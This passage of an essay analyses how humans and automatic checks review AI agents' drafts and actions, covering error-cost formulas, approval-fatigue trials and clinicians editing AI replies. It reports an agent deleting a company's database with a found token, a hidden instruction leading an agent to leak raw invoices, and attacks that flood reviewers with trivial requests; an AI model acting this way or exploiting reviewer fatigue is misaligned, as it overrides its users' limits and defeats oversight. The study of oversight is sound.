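Now suppose the worker misjudges the agent's error rate, believing it is 0.5% when it is really 5%. Since 0.5% is below the threshold, she releases every draft unread. She appears to save about nine minutes per draft in checking and repairs, but the total loss per draft, including harm from escaped errors, rises from 14.4 to 30 minutes. Nearly six times as many errors escape. If her manager measures only how many tickets she closes, she looks like the best worker in the shop, even though a colleague has to deal with the resulting complaints.

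Smaller mistakes about the error rate matter much less. If she believes the rate is 2.5%, half the true figure, she checks for 5.4 minutes and lets through twice as many errors, but the combined loss from checking time and missed errors rises by only 1.5 minutes per draft. In general, if she underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, she lets through *m* times as many errors and the combined loss rises by κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft.

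A reviewer loses less by distrusting an agent than by over-trusting it to the same degree. If she believes that half the drafts are wrong, ten times the true rate, she checks each one for about 20 minutes. This adds seven minutes to her total loss per draft, less than half of what overrating the agent tenfold would add. The gap is wider for worse agents. When more than about 8.5% of drafts are faulty, tenfold over-trust adds 33.5 minutes per draft, while tenfold distrust still adds seven. Over-trust is worse because the number of faulty drafts a reviewer misses grows in proportion to her error, while a distrustful reviewer's checking time grows only with the logarithm of hers.

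Yue's account of her inbox shows one way over-trust arises. She said she had become overconfident because the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Managing that inbox was an easier task than managing her real one.

A worker can also check too little even when she judges the agent accurately. Suppose she knows that 5% of the drafts are faulty but bears only a tenth of the harm, 60 minutes instead of 600. Her own threshold for checking is then 5/50, or 10%, so checking isn't worth it to her. She behaves like the over-trusting worker, but training her to be more sceptical of AI wouldn't change her behaviour.

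The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Over-trust would produce this result, but consultants who judged the model correctly and had little at stake would also have checked little. Lijo suggests that an experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate.

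### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo ran such an experiment, but with an AI model as the reviewer. Its results are evidence only about AI reviewers, and he draws no conclusions from them about people.

The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs against companies' official filings. Each brief contained nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and had either no error or one that Lijo had planted, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. The prompt said to assume that each lookup takes three minutes and each escaped error loses ten hours. Checking the whole brief therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts are faulty.

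Lijo first fixed the number of lookups to see how the catch rate grew. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup added the most to the catch rate, as in the search formula. The formula never reaches 100%, but the reviewer did because nine lookups were enough to check all nine figures in the brief.

Next, the prompt stated the true error rate and let the reviewer decide how much to check. The reviewer checked more when the rate was higher, as predicted, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. It checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews when the stated rate was 2%, and everything in all of them when the rate was 10% or more. So the experiment doesn't support the smooth increase in checking time that the formula describes. It also couldn't test whether escapes stay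 constant as agents improve, because a reviewer that checks every figure lets no errors through.

The effect of over-trust was much clearer. In these trials, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the prompt gave the correct rate, the reviewer checked something in all 40 reviews and no errors got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the times the prompt assigned to checking and to harm, understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later harm.

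The reviewer's mistake was not looking up the lines that exposed the wrong figure. Across these trials, whenever it looked one up, it corrected the figure. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but then checked nothing. Errors still escaped in 17.5% of the briefs. Companies that run AI reviewers should therefore be careful about putting a reassuring accuracy figure in the prompt, and shouldn't count on a warning to offset it.

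The test covered one reviewer model and one type of task, and the prompt supplied prices that a reviewer in a real company would seldom have. Lijo set his hypotheses and analysis before the main run but did not file them with an outside registry. He planned to include the drafting model's own errors, but it made none in 140 briefs, so the result is based on planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

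### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that a draft has at most one error that matters. The AI Village emails often contained several false claims, and a reviewer who corrects one may feel that she has done her job and approve the email with the others still in it. In such cases, more errors will escape than the formulas predict. Fewer may escape when the same error recurs across drafts. If the shop's agent invents a policy and repeats it in forty replies, a worker who finds it once can search for the other thirty-nine.

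The assumption that the chance of finding the error is the same each minute is also doubtful, because some errors are obvious and others are well hidden. Lijo tried two other detection curves. Under both, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed and the escape rate changed as the agent improved. The finding about over-trust held up better. In all 12 comparisons, the over-trusting worker was at least as fast as a well-informed one and let through at least as many errors.

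Some errors leave no trace in anything the reviewer can see. Suppose a fifth of errors are like this and the agent's error rate is 5%. Then at least 1% of drafts will get through with an error however long the reviewer checks, and about 1.8% will with the best checking time. If the agent's error rate falls to 2%, the 1.8% falls to about 1.2%, because the agent makes fewer of the errors that the reviewer could never have caught. So the claim that a more accurate agent only saves time is strictly true only if a patient enough reviewer could find every error.

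The worker also has to know the agent's error rate, and she cannot learn it from her own corrections. The less she checks, the fewer errors she finds and the safer the agent seems, so she may come to trust it too much and check even less. The error rate can also differ between tasks. An agent that is wrong in 5% of all drafts might be wrong in 1% of replies about delivery dates and 20% of those about customs fees. With the costs in the example, the best checking time would be under a minute for delivery dates and about 16 minutes for customs fees, rather than 8.9 minutes for both.

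Finally, the formula requires a finite value for the harm from an escaped error, which Lijo does not try to measure. A rough estimate is often good enough, because the best checking time rises only with the logarithm of that value. If the harm is valued at 1,200 minutes instead of 600, the worker should check for about three and a half minutes longer. If it is valued at 60,000 minutes, she should check for 32 minutes in total, and about one draft in 12,000 would still go out with an error.

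Whether one in 12,000 is acceptable depends on what the error does. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The company restored a partial backup but was still missing significant data. The founder said that the agent had found an access token elsewhere in the system and that nothing limited what the token could do. An average cost per draft is of little use to a company that a single missed error could put out of business. Such a company would do better to restrict the agent's credentials and keep backups where the agent can't reach them than to have a reviewer spend another ten minutes checking.

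The formula also uses the same κ for the first draft a reviewer checks in the morning and for the fiftieth, when she may be less alert after approving forty-nine in a row and finding nothing wrong.

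## Why reviewers approve dangerous actions

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied how well staff who watched control panels or searched X-ray images stayed alert when almost nothing went wrong. Newer experiments showed people approval prompts from AI agents. In one, run by Anthropic, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands.

### Starting from the agent's answer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes automation bias from the related effect of anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Suppose a customer of the online shop wants compensation for a late parcel. A worker who writes the reply herself looks up the order and settles on £25. If the agent's draft already offers £40, she only asks herself whether £40 is unreasonable, and she may well approve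 it even if she doesn't trust the software.

A draft's appearance can also mislead the reviewer, because a language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

Permission prompts also usually arrive while the developer is doing something else, and people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and according to Mitchell and colleagues, people don't easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. A request to delete a database can appear in the same box, with the same button, as the thirty file-listing requests before it.

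### Errors that hardly ever appear

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, a tendency researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searched simulated baggage scans for a target. Their miss rate rose four-fold when the share of scans with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

The four-fold rise is in the share of targets missed, so rare errors can still do less harm in total. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faulty drafts when half of all drafts are faulty, and 40% when one in a hundred is. In 1,000 drafts, she would miss 50 errors in the first case and four in the second. If her miss rate had stayed at 10%, she would have missed only one in the second case. A more accurate agent therefore still reduces the number of missed errors, but by less than the drop in its error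 rate suggests.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport security officers among the people who show it, along with drivers, who notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare. The highest reported miss rates in actual work are 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

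A reviewer who followed the cost formula in the previous section would also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because she would have less reason to keep looking. But the laboratory results suggest that people don't miss rare targets only by choice. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one change helped people detect more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Habit may explain some misses, since people who keep answering "nothing there" can start to give that answer too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

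Reading a command differs from searching a picture because a developer can notice every part of the command and still misunderstand it. The experiments suggest that attention falls when errors are rare, but they are weaker evidence of how much it falls for approval prompts.

### Supervising work one no longer does

Reviewers can lose the knowledge they need. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, using chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to watch for faults. She pointed out that operators gain knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and recall it efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who only watches the machine therefore gradually loses skill.

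Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated systems depended on skills operators had gained by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. The online shop could face the same problem with customs fees. A worker who answered customs questions herself for five years can spot a wrong fee in a draft, but a colleague who has only approved drafts may miss it because she has learned only what the agent's answers usually look like.

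Reviewers also don't know the current state of the work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who returns from lunch to a permission prompt hasn't had that preparation.

She cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

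The argument about skill applies to AI agents more directly than the half-hour limit does. Someone who approves emails has to respond to each one and can take time to look things up, while Bainbridge's operators watched a steady display and might have had seconds to act.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of an experiment that the company used to justify the change.

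Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

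Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automatic reviewer judged the same commands and blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat.

This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason testers rejected so few dangerous commands. Even early in their sessions, they approved about 83% of them, so most would still have gone through if every tester had stayed as alert as at the start.

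### How little the testers added to the automatic check

In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the automatic reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both must have blocked 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
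| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the testers and the automatic reviewer approved it, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been blocked, compared with 89.0% for the automatic reviewer alone. The testers would therefore have added about 0.6 percentage points to the automatic reviewer's catch rate, while the automatic reviewer would have added 76 points to theirs.

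If testers and the automatic reviewer had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer allowed. They caught six (5%), and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The commands that the automatic reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too. This weakens the common argument that a second reviewer helps because people and machines notice different things.

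A company that used both the automatic check and human review in practice might get a different result. Reviewers who saw only what the check had passed would receive fewer prompts, which might help them concentrate. But they would also know that the check had found nothing wrong, and dangerous commands would be even rarer among the commands they saw.

### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these numbers in an announcement meant to persuade customers to accept a new default. The announcement also promotes longer unattended sessions, which are good for Anthropic's business. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and with 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The doubts are about how closely the set-up resembles real work.

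The testers had little to lose if a command wiped a folder in an artificial environment, and their job was to finish the session. Lijo's formula predicts that a reviewer who bears almost none of the harm will hardly check, even if she judges the risk correctly. Developers working on their own company's database have a much stronger reason to read the command. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and Anthropic calls the planted commands clearly dangerous.

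Planting only one dangerous command per tester keeps danger rare, as it is in ordinary use, and means testers can't learn from one trap to expect another. But one observation per person can't show whether a minority of testers were always careful or everyone was careful some of the time. A company could give the riskiest approvals to a consistently careful minority, though choosing the right people wouldn't help much if everyone's attention comes and goes.

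The 5% figure also needs care, because Anthropic does not explain how it decided when each tester would see the planted command. If testers who clicked through faster were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, the late group would contain more hasty people, and some of the decline would reflect that difference rather than fatigue.

The announcement also omits how many harmless commands each reviewer blocked in the trial, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Software may also recognise a command swapped in from outside more easily than a real mistake, which tends to look like a sensible next step. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automatic reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. Some of those actions were collected because an employee had refused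 to approve them, so developers do catch some dangerous actions at work, though Anthropic doesn't report how many.

Data from real use also favour the automatic reviewer, but they are weaker evidence than the trial. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users had chosen their own mode and might have used the two modes for different work. The safety systems could also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

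Anthropic gives customers more cautious advice than its headline result would suggest. In March, it wrote that the automatic reviewer was "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers did in the trial, which is plausible but wasn't tested.

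### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. The company sees such a high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Like the shop's log of corrections, the rate alone can't settle this. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous prompts that users reject, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that they reject, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. The overall rejection rate is

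*d* *s* + (1 − *d*) *f*

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch dangerous prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects every dangerous prompt and 2.9% of harmless ones approves 97% of all prompts, as does a reviewer who rejects 3% of harmless prompts and no dangerous ones. The trial avoided this problem because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

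Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users who have exempted routine commands no longer see prompts for them, so the commands they are still asked about should be somewhat riskier than the agent's commands in general. That makes the 97% approval rate more worrying than if it covered all commands, but the approvals could still be correct.

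An approval does not always express what the user wants, either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said they adjusted their scrutiny to the task's importance, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat them as a stable preference and stop asking.

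### Why users reject 39% of plans

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rejection rate for single steps. This shows that users aren't simply agreeing to whatever it proposes.

The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous action in one. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. A plan may leave out a feature or rest on a misunderstanding, or the user may have thought of something better after reading it. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, because the agent has not started. Rejecting a single command interrupts work already under way, and the user may not know what the agent should do instead. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the 39% without knowing how many of the plans were faulty, and the 3% has the same limitation.

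A survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues also suggests that people who review code carefully can be careless about approving commands. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. One reason may be that code can be inspected later, while a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

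Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, which could explain the result. The measure also sets a low bar, since approving "at least one type" of action without close review could mean nothing riskier than approving file reads. The finding is still a reason to doubt that warning developers about past accidents will be enough to change how they respond to prompts.

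### Two arguments against relying on the reviewer

Many laws rely on a person being able to supervise a machine's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend such supervision for public bodies, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. In a typical case, a judge sees an algorithm's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial.

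Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The research he reviewed mostly suggests that people cannot reliably provide that oversight. As a result, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because people expect the overseer to correct the errors. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can also blame the junior official who accepted the output.

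The problem of people overseeing algorithms poorly applies fairly well to AI agents, since an approval prompt also requires a judgement at the moment of decision. The false sense of security depends more on the organisation. Developers who run an agent on their own machines bear the consequences of a bad approval. The shop's worker, who approves replies that her manager has decided to automate, is closer to Green's junior official. Green's survey of policy texts can show what lawmakers assumed, but not how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if no law had promised human oversight.

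Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval before using it. Under this rule, the shop's manager would have to measure the workers' catch rate before relying on it. Green does not want the algorithm to decide alone.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and results, so she falls back on shortcuts such as trusting the plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the underlying work, she also loses the skill she needs to check it properly. More capable agents make both problems worse, because they produce more to check and need correcting less often.

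Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the decline reinforce itself. Companies often train and evaluate models on signals of user approval. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, a company that counts those approvals as successes will train its next model to produce more of them, even if no developer intends this. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

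Their position paper draws on other people's research. For evidence on experienced developers, it relies repeatedly on the interview study that Passi co-wrote with Dhanorkar and others. Much of the evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Anthropic's trial offers some support for a decline within a session, from 17% to 5%, but no tester took part long enough to lose a skill. A study that followed reviewers of agents for a year and regularly tested them on planted errors would provide much better evidence on the long-term claim.

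The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The argument about speed is weaker, because an agent that improves quickly may also need less correction. But authorising an action does differ from reading a result, and practice cannot give a reviewer information that the prompt leaves out.

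### Whether the prompts are to blame

That suggests people may instead approve dangerous actions because the prompts are bad, and might do well with better ones. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say no interface can fully make up for long sessions or for a reviewer who lacks the relevant skill. Two experiments from outside Anthropic are relevant to this disagreement.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied twelve requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one example, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so even an attentive reviewer could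 approve the request.

Volunteers approved 55.0% of the malicious requests when a conventional prompt gave only a short description. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth version used the same facts as the log to state the action's consequence, and volunteers approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from adding the information. The further drop from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points better to four points worse.

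Better prompts had drawbacks. With the fourth version, the median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and volunteers approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. Each version had only 20 volunteers, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a preregistered study that tested people from outside the software industry on everyday tasks. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or denied each action based on a plain-language description. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

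Some of those actions were hardly dangerous. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

| Experiment | What the prompt showed | Dangerous or unrequested actions | Share blocked |
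|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Details, instructions, history and consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Prompt design can't explain all of the large gap between 13.6% and the other figures. Bad requests were common in both outside experiments, and neither involved more than 18 decisions. The low-prevalence effect predicts that people will do well under those conditions, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. Missing information also explains little about Anthropic's trial, because the danger was in the text of the prompt. The experiments do show that people can review agents' actions under some conditions, but nobody has yet tested clear prompts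 on people who see one bad request in several hundred.

Results from Yan's other groups suggest that approval depends on more than a prompt's wording. Some participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could allow them, forbid them or be asked each time, and they mostly chose to be asked. When the assistant then asked about the unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything, although the descriptions were identical. Yan did not establish why. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had forbidden an action never saw a prompt for it, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately.

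In another group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Although most of the prompts they saw were for things they had not asked for, participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, a rate no higher than in the group that saw every prompt. Removing routine requests did not by itself make these participants more suspicious of the rest, but with at most 18 prompts in either group, there was little fatigue for the filter to relieve.

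The number of requests should matter more in longer sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. If each request tires the reviewer a little, sending more eventually lowers safety, because she starts to approve dangerous actions along with the rest. The safest system therefore sends fewer actions for review than it could.

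An attacker can exploit the same limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can influence an agent could make it request dozens of trivial permissions before a dangerous one. The early requests would be safe, so the reviewer would be right to approve them.

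## What happens when doctors review AI drafts

The experiments on approval prompts used artificial tasks, but doctors have reviewed AI drafts of messages to real patients since 2023. Medicine is one of the best places to study draft-then-review in daily use because doctors know the subject and sign what they send, and other doctors can judge afterwards whether a reply was wrong. However, studies of daily use mostly measured time, and the clearest figures on missed errors come from a simulation and from dictated notes.

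### From a patient's message to a signed reply

Many American clinics keep their records in software from Epic, which also runs a portal where patients can message their doctors. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe a system at Stanford that drafted replies to these messages. A small model sorted each message into one of four types, such as test results or medications. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using the message, basic data such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last visit. The clinician saw the message and the draft, and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

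Nothing reached the patient until the clinician sent it. At the University of California San Diego, the software also added a notice by default that it had generated part of the message and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message.

A doctor can easily ignore a draft and write the reply herself, as she did before, whereas a developer who ignores a permission prompt leaves the agent waiting. A low rate of use in medicine therefore doesn't show how often doctors reject drafts, and many of the unused drafts may have been correct.

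Products called AI scribes use a similar process for consultation notes. A microphone records the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, which the clinician reviews before it enters the record.

### Use and time in live studies

Garcia and colleagues gave 162 Stanford clinicians access to AI-drafted replies for five weeks in the summer of 2023 and compared those weeks with the five before. The study had no control group. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. In primary care, pharmacists used 44%, while physicians and advanced practitioners used 15%. Replies took about 12 seconds longer than before, but this difference could be due to chance.

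That is weak evidence on whether using a draft saves time. These clinicians used drafts in only about 11% of their replies, so even if each draft they used had saved a full minute, the average reply would have been less than ten seconds faster. Replies took over four minutes on average, and the study could not have detected so small a difference.

The clinicians did report less strain. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the task-load score fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100. Using the drafts can't easily explain the whole drop. The 58 physicians and advanced practitioners in gastroenterology used about one draft each over the five weeks. Even if the 21 of them who answered the surveys had used all of those drafts, they would have used only about three each, yet their average score fell by 16 points. Perhaps reading a draft helps a doctor even when she writes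 her own reply, or perhaps people who join a pilot expect to feel better.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) had a stronger design. The researchers randomised 52 volunteer physicians in San Diego to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without drafts as further controls. Access to drafts raised reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. The time from starting a reply to sending it fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

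Before the pilot, these physicians typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying, so the drafts saved them perhaps four seconds of replying and added perhaps six of reading. A physician has to read a draft to decide whether to use it. If each draft adds six seconds of reading and she uses one in five, that one has to save her 30 seconds to make up for the time spent on all five.

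Other live studies found similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises one in which clinicians used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts, and another in which they used 17.5%. In the second study, only 2.6% of drafts were sent with little or no editing. Rewriting the model's instructions did not change how often clinicians used the drafts, but use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a later and larger study of more than 55,000 messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians used about 20% of the drafts, and response times improved by 7%. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message but cautions that the effort of reviewing drafts may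 cancel it out. Clinicians also chose which drafts to use, so part of the saving could come from their using drafts for easier messages.

The evidence of saved time is somewhat better for scribes. *For the record*, a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), describes a trial that compared two commercial scribes with usual care. Only one of them did better than usual care, and the improvement was modest. Before-and-after studies generally report less time per note, but most had no control group, and several also found that notes grew longer. In a simulation, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft note.

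The studies of drafted replies tested early systems, mostly GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (October 2026), clinicians rated drafts from two systems the hospital ran itself above Epic's and expected to edit them less. The study covered 51 messages and left open whether better drafts save any working time.

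### What the Dartmouth analysis measured

A much-reported 2026 study does not fill that gap, because the researchers timed nobody and the hospital did not use AI drafts for live messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) announced the study as an analysis of 146,000 conversations from a portal "that uses AI to draft responses", and reported that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would spend writing. According to the paper itself, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues' *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), the researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations, each a patient's message and a clinician's own reply, as training data and evaluated drafts on 700 messages.

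The researchers had models draft replies to those messages. An automated judge then compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted how much the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply. By this measure, the best models would cut a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it cut the edits by only 24%. Doctors differ so much in what they would write that a low score can't show a draft is wrong, only that this doctor would have written something different. These differences help explain why clinicians discard so many usable drafts.

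In Dartmouth's announcement, co-author Tim Burdick, a family doctor, says physicians he works with report that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps much only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it, and that a doctor who has to change 75% might as well start from scratch. These figures are impressions, and the team plans to measure editing time in future work. A Stanford collection would suit that purpose better. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a 2025 paper, uses this collection of 146,681 messages from live use, each with the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent.

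### Dangerous drafts and what doctors did with them

Some doctors do read the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues printed a few next to the replies physicians sent. One patient was losing weight on a drug and mentioned that the pharmacy stocked a 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to prescribe it and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the friendly opening, removed the offer, and asked what the patient thought about a dose that was "fairly high" and carried a risk of side effects.

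In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how dangerous AI drafts are and how doctors respond to them. GPT-4 wrote 100 imaginary messages from cancer patients, an oncologist corrected them, and GPT-4 drafted the answers. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages on their own and later edited drafts until they were fit to send. In 156 ratings of the unedited drafts, the doctors saw a risk of severe harm 11 times (7.1%) and a risk of death once (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, and few contained wrong medical facts.

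The edited replies stayed close to the drafts. They averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for the replies doctors wrote on their own. The kinds of advice in the edited replies did not differ measurably from those in the drafts, but they differed sharply from those in the doctors' unaided replies. Doctors writing unaided more often told patients to come in, while the drafts contained more education and more advice on managing symptoms at home.

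Editing AI drafts also raised doctors' agreement on what a reply should contain from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be an improvement, since agreement of 0.10 suggests that a patient's advice depended heavily on who answered. It could also mean that doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of making their own, as suspected by Chen and colleagues, who mention automation bias and anchoring. The second possibility is more worrying because the harmful drafts were wrong about urgency. Chen and colleagues give harm ratings only for the drafts before editing, so the study doesn't show what share of harmful errors the doctors caught.

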